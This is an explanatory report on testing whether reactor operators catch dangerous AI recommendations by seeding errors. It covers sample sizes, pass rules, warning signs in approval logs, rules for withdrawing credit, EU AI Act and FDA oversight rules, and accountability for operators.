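It takes 29 tests without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an operator's probability of missing a dangerous recommendation is below 0.1. Five tests rule out very little, because an operator who misses three dangerous recommendations in ten would still pass all five about one time in six.

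The test can also fail good operators. An operator who misses 5 per cent, half of what the reactor can tolerate, has only a 23 per cent chance of passing all 29 tests. A longer series that allows a few misses gives the same assurance and is fairer.

| Tests | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the operator misses 2% | Chance of passing if the operator misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 56% | 23% |
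| 46 | 1 | 77% | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 88% | 41% |

The plant has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 29 tests, records a miss and then carries on to 46, it gives the operators two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95 per cent.

If the working value of 0.3 is right for the reactor, operators will miss about nine of the first 29 seeded errors. An engineer should warn the managers of this in advance, since they may otherwise conclude that the tests are unfair.

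### The published plant drills

Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills, which are among the few published tests of operators at working chemical plants. The operators passed all of them. The table gives the upper bounds for each response and for each company's drills combined.

| Company | Responses | Drills per response | Upper bound for one response | Upper bound for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
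| A | 2 | 6 and 12 | 39% and 22% | 15% |
| B | 4 | 5 | 45% | 14% |
| C | 6 | 10 | 26% | 5% |
| All three | 12 | 98 in total | | 3% |

None of the 12 responses had enough drills of its own to support a PFD of 0.1. The evidence on speed is better. In every case, the average response took less than half the time allowed, for example 7 minutes out of 15 for a compressor drum running low on liquid.

Bridges and colleagues also advise allowing for the stress of a real event, preferably by doubling the error rate observed in drills. Because the observed rate here is zero, doubling it changes nothing, and it makes more sense to double the upper bound. For all 98 drills, the doubled bound is 6 per cent, which still supports a PFD of 0.1, but for a response with ten drills it is 52 per cent. A plant would need 59 drills without a miss to keep the doubled bound below 10 per cent.

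Whatever the bound, it leaves out detection, which for the reactor is the larger part of the problem:

miss probability = 1 − (1 − chance of failing to detect) × (1 − chance of failing to respond)

With a failure probability of 0.3 for detection and the drills' bound of 0.03 for the response, the total failure probability is 0.32. Even a perfect response would reduce it only to 0.3.

### When results can be pooled

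The three companies' combined bound of 3 per cent is valid only if all 98 drills sampled much the same thing. The sites believed the drills did, and according to Bridges and colleagues, the sites proposed sorting responses into general types and testing perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the combinations of person and task. They reasoned that people handle similar situations in similar ways and that every response had succeeded.

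The first reason is plausible for people with the same training who respond to similar alarms in one control room. The second is weak, because operators who fail one response in five would still pass five drills out of five about a third of the time, so these perfect scores cannot show that the tasks are equally reliable. Pooling across companies is harder to defend than pooling within one, since training, shift lengths and instructions differ. Only company C has enough drills to get below 10 per cent without data from the other companies.

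At the reactor, the plant can reasonably pool the four operators' test results if it tests each operator in proportion to the shifts they work. The barrier calculation needs the average miss probability because a dangerous recommendation may arrive on any shift. But the average can hide one operator's poor performance. If three operators miss 2 per cent and the fourth misses 30 per cent, the average is 9 per cent and the plant passes, even though the frequency of runaways on the fourth operator's shifts is three times the tolerable level.

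The plant should count successes separately for each kind of error. Twenty-nine successes with feed rates above the written limit are not evidence that the operator will catch feed that is too concentrated or a cut that is too small. To claim a PFD of 0.1 for each of the three, the plant needs 29 successes for each, or 87 in all. It should also start a new count when an update changes the operator's screen, because the earlier results come from a different task.

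### Warning signs between tests

Managers will want to use the daily figures from the approval log. Each figure can indicate a problem, but it can also have a harmless explanation or miss some problems.

| Sign | What it may mean | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate rises | Operators have stopped checking | The software may have improved |
| Approval rate falls | Operators are checking more carefully | They may distrust the software and refuse at random |
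| Time per approval falls | Operators are skipping the comparison | They may have become quicker at it |
| Time per approval rises | Checks are more thorough | The operator may be away from the screen |
| Few overrides later prove correct | Operators refuse without good reason | Nearly all recommendations are sound, so this is normal |
| Most overrides later prove correct | Operators judge well | Dangerous recommendations that they approved are not in the count |

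The approval rate is the least useful measure for judging whether operators detect dangerous recommendations, because nearly all recommendations are sound. The share of overrides later found correct is not much better. At the reactor, operators refuse about 292 sound recommendations a year, so even if they caught every dangerous one, they would be right in only one refusal out of 293.

The shortest approval times are more informative than the average. If nobody can walk to the gauge, read it and enter the value in less than 40 seconds, an approval after eight seconds is good evidence of a skipped check. An average of three minutes could hide hundreds of such approvals. But the measure stops working once it becomes a target, because operators given a minimum time can open the recommendation, do something else for a minute and then click.

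An engineer should also recheck a random sample of approvals against the gauge's own record and the laboratory's concentration figures. No other routine check can find a dangerous recommendation that nobody refused. Any worrying sign is a reason to seed more errors straight away, but the number should not be reduced just because the figures are good.

### A rule for withdrawing credit

A plant that tests its operators but has not decided what result would count as failure will probably explain away each miss. It therefore needs a rule before testing starts. A workable one for the reactor is to grant a PFD of 0.1 after 61 seeded errors with at most two misses, and to withdraw it when any of the following happens:

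- Operators miss three of the latest 61 seeded errors.
- An operator approves a real dangerous recommendation, until an investigation has established why.
- The separate gauge fails, or the written limit no longer matches the feed.
- The level of autonomy, the number of recommendations, the operator's screen or the staffing changes.
- Three months pass without a seeded error.

The first condition will sometimes penalise good operators. Operators who miss only 2 per cent still have a 12 per cent chance of missing three or more in any set of 61, and a higher chance of doing so at least once over several years. The plant can reduce this risk with longer tests, but it will then take longer to notice a real decline.

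Withdrawing the operators' credit means setting their PFD to 1, which puts the reactor at ten times the tolerable frequency. The plant must have a plan ready for this. It could cap the feed at a rate the cooling can always handle, or switch off recommendations to increase the feed. The safety department should make the decision, because the production manager has to meet the output target. Once the plant has corrected the cause, the operators should pass a complete new set of tests to regain the credit.

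According to Buser and colleagues, airport screeners who fall below a threshold often have to retrain and pass a recertification before they return to the X-ray screen. Judging individuals reliably takes many tests. For decisions that affect a person's job, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which means that at least 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. At the airport, reaching that level took an average of 214 images per screener in half a year. With the reactor's 61 seeded errors a year divided among four operators, it would take about 14 years to collect as many for each. The reactor's results can support a decision about the check, but hardly one about a particular operator, unless that operator misses errors very often.

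### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk AI system between its supplier and the company that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for reducing that bias as asymmetric.

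The user's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The company must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk to health or safety
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

A six-month log is short for the reactor because, at an average of one dangerous recommendation a year, it has only about a 39 per cent chance of containing one.

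The Act does not set a miss probability. Gan and Gan observe that it also does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it. The Act is stricter about certain biometric identifications. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, so a second person who only countersigns is not enough.

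Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to delay their application, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and employment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
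| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system in the first group that is on the market before that group's date has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A plant that buys its software in 2026 may therefore stay outside these duties for years, unless an update counts as a substantial modification.

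It is less clear whether the reactor software is high-risk. The amended Act's definition of a safety component excludes AI that solely optimises performance, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that can recommend a feed rate high enough to cause a runaway reaction seems to meet the second description, whatever its supplier calls it. To be high-risk, the software must also fall under one of the listed uses or regulated products, and software for an ordinary chemical reactor may not. AI in machinery now comes mainly under separate machinery rules. The plant needs legal advice, but the software's classification does not affect the miss probability.

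### American guidance on clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the human check to decide which software it regulates. Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. That version had replaced guidance from 2022, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

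To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. The fourth criterion, the most relevant to a human barrier, is that the software must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

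As at the reactor, the time available matters: National Law Review reports that the FDA considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the agency has not defined "time-critical". An example in the guidance gives some idea of what the term means. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary medical information may fall outside the device rules, but the same software remains a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

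The fourth criterion concerns whether the software lets a doctor review the basis for a recommendation, but the doctor may not do so. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues could check the case notes and still often accepted planted errors. The criterion is a sensible minimum for a human check, like requiring a separate gauge at the reactor, but meeting it does not show how often the check works.

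### The Norwegian regulator's findings

In *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* (2025), Elisabeth Lootz, a principal engineer at Havtil, Norway's offshore regulator, says that many companies rely on a constant human presence to step in if AI fails. She says they make too little use of research on how well people can do this.

A conference paper by Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) draws on audits and meetings since 2018. Many experts and managers told the regulator that their systems would be safe because humans would always be in the loop. The regulator found that companies did too little to assess workload and over-trust, particularly where they expected people to monitor AI and intervene. Companies sometimes brought users into projects late, or asked them mainly about normal operation instead of how the system would perform as a barrier in an accident. Some suppliers did not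 tell buyers when they changed or updated their software, so a plant would have no way to know when to restart its tests.

Lootz and colleagues do not say how many companies had each problem, and they also met developers who managed the risks well. Their paper therefore shows that the weaknesses exist, but not how common they are. The evidence is still useful because a regulator sees projects that companies would not choose to publish.

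The industry also had no criteria for reporting incidents that involve AI, and nobody had reported one to the regulator. The lack of reports could mean that there were no incidents or that nobody recognised them. In May 2025, Havtil sent companies a memorandum confirming that its existing requirements for risk and barrier management also apply to AI. Seeded errors could supply some of the missing data if companies shared the results.

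### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who nominally oversee automated systems tend to take the blame when the systems fail, even if they had little control. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, they absorb the moral and legal responsibility and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

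A reactor operator who sees only the software's screen would be in this position. The log would show that the operator approved the recommendation, but not that the screen gave no way to tell whether it was right. The Uber crash in Tempe is a less clear case. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the vehicle's operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had real control because she could have braked, but the company was not held criminally responsible for removing the other safeguards.

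People seem to check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission with an automated aid. Operators might well check less carefully when their names are not attached to their approvals.

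The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Accountability can make an operator look at the gauge, but only if there is a gauge and enough time to read it. Accountability also matters for people other than operators. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships between the people who use a system, those who develop it and those it affects, not just on one person overseeing a machine. The paper is an essay and doesn't test this idea, but it suggests extending named responsibility beyond the control room. The plant could name one manager responsible for the separate gauge, another for staffing, and a third for the seeded errors and the decision to withdraw credit.

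If the plant punishes operators for missing a seeded error, they have good reason to warn each other about the tests or to refuse anything unusual, and the results will no longer measure the miss probability. If the plant treats misses as information about the check, the records can also protect the operators. A company whose own tests show that its operators miss three dangerous recommendations in ten cannot easily blame an accident on one person's carelessness.
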